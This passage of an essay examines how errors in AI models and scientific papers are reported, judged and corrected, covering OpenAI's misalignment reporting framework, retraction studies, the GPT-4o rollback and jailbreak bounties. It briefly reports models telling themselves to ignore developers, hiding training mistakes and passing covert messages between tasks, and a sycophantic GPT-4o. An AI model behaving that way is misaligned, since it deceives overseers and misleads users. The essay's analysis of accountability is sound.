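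Outsiders have no formal role in the procedure as Fried and Sabin describe it. The wiki's moderator could not have opened a case, and Von Arx and Byrd could not have appealed a decision to keep one private. They would have had to persuade an OpenAI employee to act for them. The final appeal goes to the company's leaders, who have the most to lose from bad publicity.

OpenAI published six cases along with the framework. In one, an unreleased model put instructions into its own summaries, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In other cases, models hid mistakes during training or used a shared software store to pass messages between tasks that should have been separate.

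The dates suggest that a case can take months to surface. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behaviour observed in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, about 11 months before publication. Both can be right if OpenAI noticed some of the behaviour months after it happened. A reporting deadline that starts when somebody notices the behaviour does not shorten that part of the delay.

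The framework also wouldn't help the pharmacist with the paracetamol report. The six cases come from training and testing, and they concern models that did things nobody had asked for. A chatbot that confuses pounds with kilograms makes a mistake in a task the user did ask for. OpenAI has set itself no comparable deadline for ruling on an ordinary wrong answer.

### What the law requires

OpenAI defended its silence about the wiki by arguing that neither it nor other developers had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company had already signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes reporting rules. California and New York have also passed laws with reporting duties.

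| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |
| California | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| California | Such an incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An authority that can respond, such as the police |
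| New York, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours | The state |

None of these rules requires the developer to tell the public. The developer is also the first to decide whether something counts as an incident, because it must do so before reporting it.

That decision is hardest in California. Critical safety incidents there include a loss of control over an advanced model that injures or kills someone, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's staff would be the first to decide whether a model that told itself to ignore its developers showed such a risk, and if they decided it didn't, probably no one else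 would consider the question.

The EU deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so an outsider's report could trigger them if it describes serious harm and the developer reads it. This gives experts a good reason to send dated, detailed reports, but it may also give a badly run company a reason not to read them.

California goes further and requires its Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. Someone like the wiki's moderator could file a report there without OpenAI's help, but may never learn the outcome because the office will publish only anonymised summaries.

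Most of the errors that doctors and lawyers find fall below all these thresholds. The Next Web acknowledges that the wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into either category in the EU code, since it involved no security breach and little measurable harm. A wrong dose that a pharmacist catches in time harms nobody. If a child took the dose and became seriously ill, the EU's 15-day deadline might apply, but the case would not count as a catastrophe under California's law. The developer alone judges everyday mistakes, unless the injured person goes to court.

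### Judges with access

Outsiders can judge much more if a developer shows them its records. The clearest recent example is from August 2026, when researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They reached their own conclusions, but because OpenAI set the terms, they depended on the company for all their evidence.

When a university investigates a scientist, it can demand the scientist's notebooks, but it is also the scientist's employer. In both science and AI, the people with the best access to the evidence tend to have the most at stake in the result.

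Governments can get around this because they can compel a company to hand over records. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and 15 states have demanded that evidence about it be kept. But official investigations are too slow and expensive for most complaints, and regulators rarely have staff who know whether a drug dose or a legal citation is right. Officials may also have their own interests, such as protecting a local industry or looking tough before an election.

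An independent panel can work quickly when the question is narrow and needs no private data, as when cryptographers assessed Anthropic's lattice attack. But panel members may be lenient toward a company that pays them.

No single judge is best for a whole report, because a report usually makes several claims. The pharmacist claims that 660 mg is the wrong dose, that the model gives it in about 15% of runs, and that it does so because it misreads pounds as kilograms. Any pharmacist with a formulary can check the dose at least as well as the developer's engineers, but the engineers are far better placed to find the cause and to count how many parents received the same answer.

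It is harder to decide who should choose the remedy. The developer knows what a repair would cost and what else it might break, but it also has the strongest motive to do as little as possible. If the developer accepts that an answer is wrong but decides not to fix it, an outside judge can at least insist on a written reason. A regulator is worth involving when the harm is serious or the developer refuses to hand over evidence.

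The developer could easily let outsiders decide the first question. The report already contains the prompt, the answer and the formulary page, so two independent pharmacists could rule on the dose in ten minutes without seeing the developer's logs or any patient's conversation.

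## What a correction changes in the literature and in a model

After two pharmacists have ruled that 660 mg is the wrong dose, the developer still has to stop the model from giving it, and some parents may have the old answer saved on their phones. Similarly, a journal can label a retracted paper in a day, but it can't change the copies, citations and summaries other people have already made.

### Retracted papers stay in use

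*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) reports a preregistered study of this problem, in which Gracia wrote down the methods and predictions before seeing the results. Gracia drew 400 papers at random from 52,975 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. Of the 397 listed in OpenAlex, a free index of research, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. One paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* found a similar share in its field, with late citations for 234 of the 388 retracted papers that had any citations.

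A late citation isn't always a mistake, because authors sometimes cite a paper to warn about it. Gracia had an AI model read a sample of 32 citations to check whether they were warnings. Publishers' websites kept blocking the model, so it confirmed only 24, below the minimum of 28 Gracia had set in advance. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results, but Gracia treats these as examples, not as a measurement. OpenAlex labelled 392 of the 397 papers as retracted, so authors can now find out about almost all of the retractions with a free search.

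Gracia also looked for retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of research papers for training language models. The search compared the titles and years of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, leaving out short titles and titles that several papers shared. It produced 12,651 matches. In a first check, only 25 of 30 were right, which failed Gracia's standard. Gracia kept the matching rule and checked 150 new cases, of which 145 were right:

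12,651 × 145/150 ≈ 12,229

That is about a third of the papers in the search. Even at the 25-in-30 rate of the failed check, the estimate would be about 10,500. In 79% of the 145 confirmed cases, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

Some caution is reasonable because one AI model did nearly all the reading and judging, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool used in the study. But Gracia reports every failed check, and anyone can repeat the title search.

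A paper's presence in training data doesn't prove that a model repeats its findings. Gracia tested a similar question with European Union laws by comparing a model trained on a legal collection full of uncorrected errors with the model it was built from. Gracia expected the legal model to favour the erroneous wording, but it did not.

### Wikipedia and medical reviews

Wikipedia's editors often take years to correct citations of retracted papers, even though they can change a page in seconds. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, followed 1,181 such citations in the English edition. Editors had added 845 of them (72%) either before the retraction or after it without a warning in the text. A third of the 845 were still uncorrected in October 2024, and the median time to correction was 3.7 years. The median was 228 days for physical sciences and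 about five years for health sciences.

Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or put a warning in the main text. A label in the reference list didn't count. A program called RetractionBot adds such labels automatically, and editors corrected citations faster after it had labeled them. Editors took longer to correct citations of papers that were cited more often in academic work, perhaps because they hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

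Errors can also spread from retracted trials into medical advice. A *systematic review* gathers all the studies on a question and often pools their results. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from retracted trials. When they recalculated 3,902 pooled results without those trials, the direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of them and statistical significance changed in 16.0%. In total, 157 guideline documents had used evidence from 68 reviews whose conclusions the retracted trials had distorted.

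Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, checked 200,000 reviews in the life sciences and found that only 0.15%, or about 300, included retracted paper-mill articles in their evidence. But few affected reviews are corrected after a retraction. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a figure of just 5%.

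### Do chatbots notice retractions?

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended, yet the models identified only 12% to 18% as retracted. Thelwall's prompt may have lowered the score, because it limited the models to answering from the title and abstract. Many answers said only that the text did not mention a retraction.

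Models may also learn that an author has a bad reputation without learning which of the author's papers were retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, and by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5% of his namesakes' papers.

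In summer 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*). ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools marketed specifically for research did not answer all five correctly for any paper.

Counting how often a model uses retracted papers can be misleading, because a model with a low count may be inventing references, which is worse. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three models which study had reached a particular conclusion, and the right answer was always one of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT used a retracted paper in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in about 46. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper but invented references in 82 answers.

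Most of these tests used models from 2025, and current chatbots that search the web probably do better, since Gracia's study suggests that models can use a correction when shown it. The study gave five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages of EU law and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each passage carried its date and a label marking the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time, though this test was easy because the label gave away the answer.

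### Six ways to change a model

A developer that accepts an error report has more choices than a journal editor. The table compares them and gives rough times for a company that runs the model itself.

| Change | Time needed | What it fixes | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instruction: hidden text that accompanies every conversation | Hours | The flaw, as long as the model follows the instruction | Answers to questions the instruction doesn't suit |
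| Filter: a program that blocks certain questions or answers | Hours to days | Prompts that the filter recognises | Correct answers to similar prompts |
| Search source | Days to weeks | Answers that depend on that source | Answers that needed the removed material |
| Further training | Weeks to months | The flaw, if the lesson carries over to new prompts | Almost any other behaviour |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day | Flaws that the latest update introduced | The update's improvements |
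| Withdrawal | Hours | All the model's errors on the developer's service | Everything useful it did there |

The developer could address the paracetamol error by instructing the model to convert every weight to kilograms before calculating a dose. This might also prevent errors with other drugs, which makes it better than a repair that covers only one prompt. But the model may not follow the instruction in a long conversation, and another company that builds an app on the same model may write its own instructions and never receive this one.

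Filters are often too narrow, as Google's removal of the liver summaries was, or too broad. If the developer blocked all dosing questions that give a weight in pounds, and the model got 15% of them wrong, the filter would block nearly six right answers for every wrong one. A better filter would recalculate the dose and block only answers that set it too high, but someone would have to build and check that filter for each drug.

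Changing the data an AI tool searches can improve its answers to thousands of questions at once. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) tested Consensus, an AI search tool for researchers, with questions based on 21 retracted papers. In June 2025, Consensus cited 18 of them without a warning. The company then added retraction data from several sources, and in August the tool cited only five. The remaining five may be hard to eliminate because no retraction database is complete. Better search data doesn't remove what the underlying model learned in training. And if the tool hides a retracted paper, a doctor who asks about that paper won't learn that the journal retracted it.

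Further training is the only change here that can teach the model something new, but it is hard to predict how widely the model will apply what it learns, as GPT-5's uneven progress in admitting failure showed. Training also adjusts weights that the model uses for other tasks, so training on children's doses could make it worse at adult doses or more likely to refuse questions about any medicine.

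Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version didn't have the flaw, so it won't help if every version has confused pounds with kilograms. Withdrawing the model always stops the error on the developer's own service, but users also lose every good answer, and some will move to a model that is no better. For a dosing error, a developer would do best to add an instruction or a filter on the first day, which gives it time to correct the model through training.

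### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and rash decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off before release. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The results of those tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted these results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

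The users' approval was a poor guide because the update had partly trained the model to win approval. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked useful separately, but together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy under control.

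VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of flattery from the updated ChatGPT. After these reports, OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that the update had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system instruction to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The bad version was in use for up to five days.

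The rollback removed the update's improvements along with its flattery, and it left in place any sycophancy the previous version already had. OpenAI described the old version as "more balanced" but published no measurement of either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the rollback solved.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block future releases over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI made these promises within days of the rollback, so its account can't show how well it kept them.

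### Regression tests

In software, a *regression* occurs when a new version breaks something that used to work. To catch regressions, programmers keep a test for every fault they have fixed and rerun them all before each release. An AI developer can do the same with confirmed reports of model errors. The new tests for sycophancy are an example, if OpenAI runs them on every update.

A test for the paracetamol flaw should include the pharmacist's original prompt and versions with other weights, drugs and wordings, because a model can learn the right answer to one question and still confuse the units in others. For the same reason, the developer should keep some of these prompts out of the training data. The test should also include prompts about children whose weight is already in kilograms, in case the new model has started converting weights that don't need it.

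Each prompt needs repeated runs, which makes it harder to define a pass. Suppose the developer runs 500 old failures 20 times each. If the model still gets 0.1% of answers wrong, the 10,000 runs will contain about ten errors, even if the new version is no worse than the last. A rule that any error blocks the release would block nearly every release. The developer can instead take the prompts that failed, run each one a few hundred more times on both versions, and compare the results. For questions about children's doses, the developer might reasonably allow no errors.

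Someone also has to maintain the test answers. Medical guidance changes, and the physics audits showed that experts sometimes write wrong answers into tests. A mistake in a regression test is especially harmful because it can block a correct model and lead the developer to train the error back in.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that could serve as a regression test for AI research tools:

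*Rₐ* = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

If there are no supporting citations, the denominator is set to 1. An answer with 40 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, scores 0.95. Most tools will score well on ordinary topics, so the test should concentrate on fields with many retractions. A tool that invents all its references would also score a perfect 1, because papers that don't exist can't be retracted, so a developer using this score would have to check separately that the references are real.

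### Why nobody can recall released weights

All six changes depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Some developers also publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download the model and run it privately. The three models in Thelwall's test have published weights.

The developer can publish corrected weights, but it can't replace or delete the copies that people already have. It also can't force those copies to keep a new instruction or filter, because whoever runs a copy can remove both. Taking down the official download stops few people, since other sites may host the same files and others may have built new models from them. A hospital that runs a private copy and never updates it could still get the 660 mg answer years after the developer fixed the flaw.

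Permanent copies of a model help critics because anyone who doubts an old error report can run the same prompt on the same model. This is impossible once a company has changed or retired a model that only it can run.

### What a correction notice should contain

Journals have rules for retraction notices that a developer could adapt. COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019), since updated, asked journals to publish notices promptly, make them free to read, give the reason and name whoever is retracting the paper. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from the US standards body NISO, recommends that publishers attach the retracted status to the article in a form that software can read, so that databases, libraries and archives can pass it on. It also sets out who is responsible for each step and who has to be informed, according to Bakker (2024),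 who co-chaired the group that wrote it.

A notice about the paracetamol flaw might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | Exact names, with the dates when each was in use |
| Error | The model sometimes reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms, which more than doubles the dose |
| Frequency | 15% of runs on one prompt (95% interval 8–26%), with results for other drugs and wordings listed separately |
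| Change | New system instruction on the public website, with further training to follow |
| Test after the change | No errors in 3,000 runs of the same prompt, so the rate is probably below 0.1% |
| Still affected | Downloaded copies, and other companies' apps that use their own instructions |
| Advice to users | Recheck any dose based on a weight in pounds, and seek medical help if a child has taken too much |
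| Machine-readable record | A permanent identifier and a file with the fields above |

OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o rollback contain only part of this. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback but did not mention the testers' doubts. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and compared the longer second account to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails. The second account gives the dates, the likely causes and the remedy, but neither account estimates how often the model misbehaved, identifies the exact version that OpenAI restored, or advises people who had acted on the model's encouragement.

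Those people need a notice first, and a developer can reach them more easily than a journal can reach its readers. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* suggests that databases automatically alert authors who have already cited a retracted paper, but a journal has no list of the doctors who only read the paper. A developer can search its logs for questions about children's doses in pounds and write to the account holders. It can't reach people who used the chatbot without an account, and it may no longer have conversations that users deleted. Some users will also dislike a message showing that the company has searched their medical questions, so the developer should automate the search and leave the details out of the email.

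Companies that build products on the model need the notice just as urgently, because their customers may not know which model they are using. The developer has these companies' contact details because it bills them. For people who run downloaded copies, the developer can do little more than post the notice on the download page.

Other AI developers should get the notice too, in case their models confuse the same units. The people who assemble training data should also get it, because users may have posted the wrong dose on websites that the next model will learn from. A machine-readable record would let them search for pages that repeat the error and remove or label them. Otherwise, the 660 mg dose could end up in a training collection with no mention of the correction, like most of the retracted papers in peS2o.

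## Credit, pay and legal protection for people who report errors

The correction notice for the paracetamol flaw has no field for the name of the pharmacist who found it. The pharmacist spent an afternoon running 120 conversations, which benefited other people's children and a company that paid nothing for the work. Someone in that position has good reason to keep quiet. So does someone who has made a mistake, because admitting it helps everyone else but may get them fired.

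Scientists get little career credit for finding other people's errors, because universities hire and promote them mainly for their own papers. Herndon published his critique as a paper, but few errors are important enough for an article of their own. A postdoc who posts on PubPeer under a pseudonym is safer from retaliation, but can't list the comment on a CV. Tenured critics can manage without career credit or the goodwill of senior colleagues, but junior researchers need both.

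People often question the motives of critics who sign their names. In *The British lawyer using US courts to fight research fraud* (Grove, 2026), Eugenie Reich, a Boston lawyer who represents scientific whistleblowers, says that others portray them as "disgruntled competitors". Some surely are competitors, since rivals understand the methods best, but their motives don't affect whether a photograph was duplicated.

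### The suit against Data Colada

Data Colada is a blog by three business-school professors, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons, who check published behavioural research. In 2021 they privately gave Harvard evidence of what they considered fraud in four studies co-authored by Francesca Gino, a professor at its business school. They published four posts about the evidence only after Harvard had investigated and put her on leave, according to Simmons (2024) in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*. In August 2023 Gino, who denies any misconduct, sued both Harvard and the bloggers for defamation.

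The bloggers had reported privately and waited, as companies usually ask critics to do, but this did not protect them. Gino even alleged that the business school's dean had made a secret deal with them, though the judge later found that only a hearsay statement supported this.

Judge Myong Joun dismissed every claim against the bloggers in September 2024, The Harvard Crimson reported. The dismissal spared them *discovery*, the slow and expensive stage in which each side has to hand over evidence, but they had already been defendants for 13 months and had lawyers to pay. They asked the court to make Gino and her former lawyers pay their legal fees, and Joun refused in July 2025. He had found her defamation claims "weak", but the bloggers had not shown that she sued in bad faith, according to *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (Byrne, 2025).

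A critic can therefore win completely and still have to pay the legal costs. Three established professors withstood the legal action, but a postdoc facing the same action might well have deleted the posts.

The suit also gave the bloggers more evidence, because it led to the release of Harvard's 1,288-page investigation report. The report included details of what investigators identified as the original data for a 2020 study with 599 participants. Simmons compared these with the data posted for the published study and concluded that the bloggers had correctly worked out how someone had altered the data. Gino disputes Harvard's finding on that study. She says it relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts rejected, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*.

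Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of her remaining claims, but stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct. She has asked him to reconsider his ruling on the breach-of-contract claim. Harvard's claim that she defamed it and gave it a falsified dataset to rebut the allegations is still pending. Five years after the bloggers went to Harvard, no court has ruled on whether they were right about the data.

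### A $2.6 million award

Sholto David, a sleuth with a doctorate from Newcastle University, did much better in the American courts. In January 2024 he wrote a blog post about suspicious images in papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. Reich then told him about the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the US government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep part of what the government recovers. David filed a case that April.

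In December 2025 Dana-Farber agreed to pay $15 million in a settlement. The settlement was not a finding of liability, but Dana-Farber admitted that its researchers had used six federal grants for work behind 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data. David's share was $2,625,000, or 17.5%, according to the US Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*. Grove's figure of about $2.8 million seems to be a mistake, since Grove also gives the share as 17.5%. David has to split the money with his lawyers.

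Few sleuths can expect a similar award. David would have received nothing if he had only been a witness in a case the government brought itself. The law also covers only false claims for federal money, so Herndon could not have received an award for reporting an honest mistake in a spreadsheet. This gives a critic who hopes for an award a reason to describe carelessness as fraud. Still, the award has attracted lawyers, and Reich estimates that between six and twelve are now interested in such cases, compared with perhaps one besides her in 2023.

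### A bounty that paid out €10

Ruben Arslan, a co-founder of the ERROR project, had earlier tried to get people to report errors in his own papers. He started with an anonymous online form called "Tell me I'm wrong", which drew one submission. It correctly pointed out that he had misquoted some critics. He had misquoted them because the journal had sent him an outdated version of their article.

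In October 2018 he added money, setting aside €2,500. These are the main rates from Arslan, in *Bug Bounty Program*:

| Error | Payment |
|---|---|
| Typo or missing citation | A beer |
| Coding error that changes a number in the supplement | €10 |
| Coding error that changes a number in the paper, but no conclusion | €50 |
| Better statistical method that leads to a different conclusion | €100 |
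| Coding error that changes a conclusion | €200 |
| Coding error that changes the main conclusion in the abstract | €400 |

The rates partly reflect how easily two people could agree that something is an error. A missing citation can be a serious fault, but Arslan offered only a beer for reporting one, to avoid long arguments about money.

Arslan's public list of errors, *Mistakes*, shows a single cash payment. In February 2021 Steve Gangestad reported a coding error, and the €10 bounty went to a malaria charity. Gangestad had found errors in an earlier paper of Arslan's before the bounty existed, so the money was probably not his motive. Arslan himself found a more serious coding error, which changed a conclusion in a 2023 paper.

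The pay was too low for the work. If checking a paper properly takes 20 hours and one paper in four contains an error that earns a €50 reward, the checker makes an average of €12.50 per paper, or about 63 cents an hour. ERROR is more realistic because it pays reviewers even if they find nothing.

Paying for checks gets expensive, though. In Digital Science's *The TL;DR on… ERROR*, Mark Hahnel asks who would pay 1,000 francs a paper when scientists publish two million papers a year. Checking them all would cost two billion francs a year, but nobody needs to check every paper, and a funder could start with those that doctors or governments rely on. His colleague Leslie McIntosh raises a problem that is much easier to fix. She dislikes the term "bounty hunters" because it implies that people who make honest errors are criminals.

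### Rewarding people who admit mistakes

ERROR also pays the authors whose work it checks, but nobody seems to have tested whether this makes authors more willing to admit errors. The offer of a few hundred francs evidently wasn't enough to get most of the selected authors to take part, though even fewer might have agreed without it. Paying authors for each error they admit would reward careless authors more than careful ones. It makes more sense to pay them for sharing their data, whatever the reviewer finds.

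Making corrections less painful might help more than payment. Correcting the misquotations took Arslan from March to August and more than 40 emails, and the journal cut his explanation and rewrote what was left. In his announcement of the bounty, Arslan (2018) admits that he dreaded another correction. If someone who invites criticism feels that way, an author who notices a mistake in an old paper will be strongly tempted to leave it uncorrected.

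Institutions can also get credit for reporting their own errors. Dana-Farber voluntarily told the government about further allegations, and the Justice Department took this into account in the settlement. The department did not say how much money this saved Dana-Farber, so other institutions can't tell whether disclosure is worthwhile. Regulators could offer AI developers the same kind of leniency, because a company that publishes its model's errors may otherwise look worse than a rival that hides them.

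### What AI developers pay for and what they forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for *universal jailbreaks*, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful questions, but they impose strict secrecy on the people who find them.

| Programme | Pay | Publication | Telling other affected companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological weapons | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Secrecy agreement | Not clearly allowed |
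| Anthropic, weapons | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Only with Anthropic's consent | Not clearly allowed |
| Anthropic, cyberattack jailbreaks | None | Allowed once the timing is agreed | Allowed |
| Anthropic, security faults | Yes | Allowed once Anthropic confirms in writing | Allowed for similar faults in their products |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* states that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement). In July 2026 OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, but kept the NDA, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). The quoted clause makes no exception for findings that OpenAI rejects, so a researcher could go unpaid and still be barred from telling anyone why they think OpenAI was wrong.

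Anthropic's bug bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks, introduced in its current form in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, has a similar rule. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its ban on disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without "express consent". They argue that such agreements can indefinitely stop researchers from warning governments and other developers, even if the same jailbreak works on several companies' models. Some laws may protect a researcher who goes to a regulator anyway, but the researcher would need a lawyer to find out whether they apply.

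Anthropic's cyber programme avoids most of these problems because it requires no secrecy agreement. Researchers can publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing, so researchers have to choose between being paid for a biology finding they must keep secret and being free to discuss a jailbreak for cyberattacks.

Under the terms that Anthropic posts on HackerOne for ordinary security faults, it pays finders, offers to name them in anything it publishes, and promises that it will "never attempt to restrict" reports about similar faults elsewhere. But finders must not reveal even that a fault exists until Anthropic gives written permission, and the terms set no deadline for this. When Anthropic finds faults in other companies' software, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* does set deadlines. Anthropic aims to share the details of serious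 faults after 30 days and of lesser ones after 45, or sooner if a fix is out. It could reasonably let outsiders disclose faults in its own systems on the same schedule, with extensions when a repair takes longer.

A programme can also loosen its secrecy terms after it starts. In Project Glasswing, companies use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for software faults. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* quotes Anthropic as saying that the partners had asked for confidentiality at first, and that it later adapted the terms so they could share important findings more widely.

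Anthropic pays only for the first report of a fault that it can reproduce. This sensibly avoids paying twice for one repair, but it would be a bad rule for reports of wrong answers. A pharmacist who spent a week testing a flaw would get nothing if someone else had sent in one reproducible example the day before, even though the pharmacist's report might be more useful because it would contain an error rate.

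In practice the pharmacist gets nothing either way. OpenAI rewarded 409 security vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, but neither company has a standing reward for reporting ordinary wrong answers. Unlike the jailbreak researchers, though, the pharmacist can press a feedback button without first signing a secrecy agreement.

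### When secrecy makes sense

Developers have good reason to keep a weapons jailbreak secret. Anyone can copy a prompt in seconds, while the developer may need weeks to block it. Some prompts should probably never be published, because even after the developer blocks them, they may still work on another company's model or on downloaded weights that nobody can repair.

This doesn't justify hiding everything else about the case. The public can learn that someone broke a model's safeguards, and how long the repair took, without seeing the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to cover full prompts and harmful answers, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Broader secrecy terms can also lead some researchers to refuse to sign and to post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

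Secrecy about an ordinary error mostly harms users. A parent who knows that a chatbot confuses pounds with kilograms can check the dose, while a criminal gains almost nothing from knowing it. If people ask the paracetamol question 10,000 times a year and the model gets it wrong 15% of the time, a 90-day delay in publishing means about 370 wrong doses that a warning might have caught. The finder should be free to publish at once, after removing any private details about patients.

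A few ordinary errors are harder to classify. Suppose an insurer's model approves false claims whenever they are written in a certain layout. Nobody has attacked the model, but fraudsters could exploit the error if they knew about the layout. A short delay before publishing it is reasonable, because the information would help fraudsters more than it would help honest customers.

### Safe harbor

A *safe harbor* is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith. Researchers want one because ordinary testing can break a company's rules. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that terms of service often forbid "automatic data collection". A pharmacist who used a script to run one prompt 3,000 times might break that rule and lose their account, or get the whole hospital's suspended.

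*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, by Longpre and colleagues, points out that people who report conventional security faults usually have legal protection, an established reporting platform and a chance of payment, while people who report other AI flaws mostly have none of these. It asks companies to extend safe harbor to people who report those other flaws. HackerOne, whose staff helped write the proposal, has also supported an exemption from US copyright law for good-faith AI research, and urged the Justice Department to give AI researchers the protection it already gives security researchers.

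Researchers have got only part of the protection they wanted. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its security policy, but that policy excludes hallucinations and other problems with a model's answers. The promise also doesn't rule out closing someone's account. It applies only if Anthropic decides, "in our sole determination", that the person acted in good faith, which may not reassure a researcher whose findings would embarrass the company.

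US law does not provide this protection either, at least in the measures closest to the request. The Copyright Office recommended against the proposed exemption in October 2024, largely because it was not convinced that copyright law was the obstacle researchers faced. California's law on advanced AI protects some employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but it does not protect an outside pharmacist who reports an error.

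Safe harbor should be easier to arrange in AI than in science, because the AI developer is usually the one that would sue testers or close their accounts. It can remove most of the risk by promising in advance to do neither, whereas Harvard could not have promised the Data Colada bloggers that Gino wouldn't sue them. The developer could also list what testers may do, such as running a harmless prompt thousands of times, so that their protection doesn't depend on its opinion of their motives.

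### Can a paid critic stay independent?

A critic who depends on a developer's money has a reason to soften their criticism. OpenAI chooses who joins its biology programme and decides whether to pay for partial successes, so a researcher who makes a living from such programmes may hesitate to criticise the company in public. The METR and Redwood researchers who examined the Hugging Face break-in faced similar pressure over access.

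Experts sometimes criticise developers who pay them. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers, and he still published an article that criticises them by name. It also matters little who paid for evidence if anyone can check it. The pharmacist's 120 conversations would be just as convincing if the developer had paid for them.

The greater danger is that paid critics will leave things out. If a developer pays for reports of jailbreaks but not of wrong doses, people who need the money will look for jailbreaks, and readers won't know which other errors went unreported. A secrecy agreement makes this worse because it can also keep completed reports from the public. A developer that wants credible critics should therefore publish fixed rates, so that critics don't have to please it to get paid, and let critics publish findings that it rejects.

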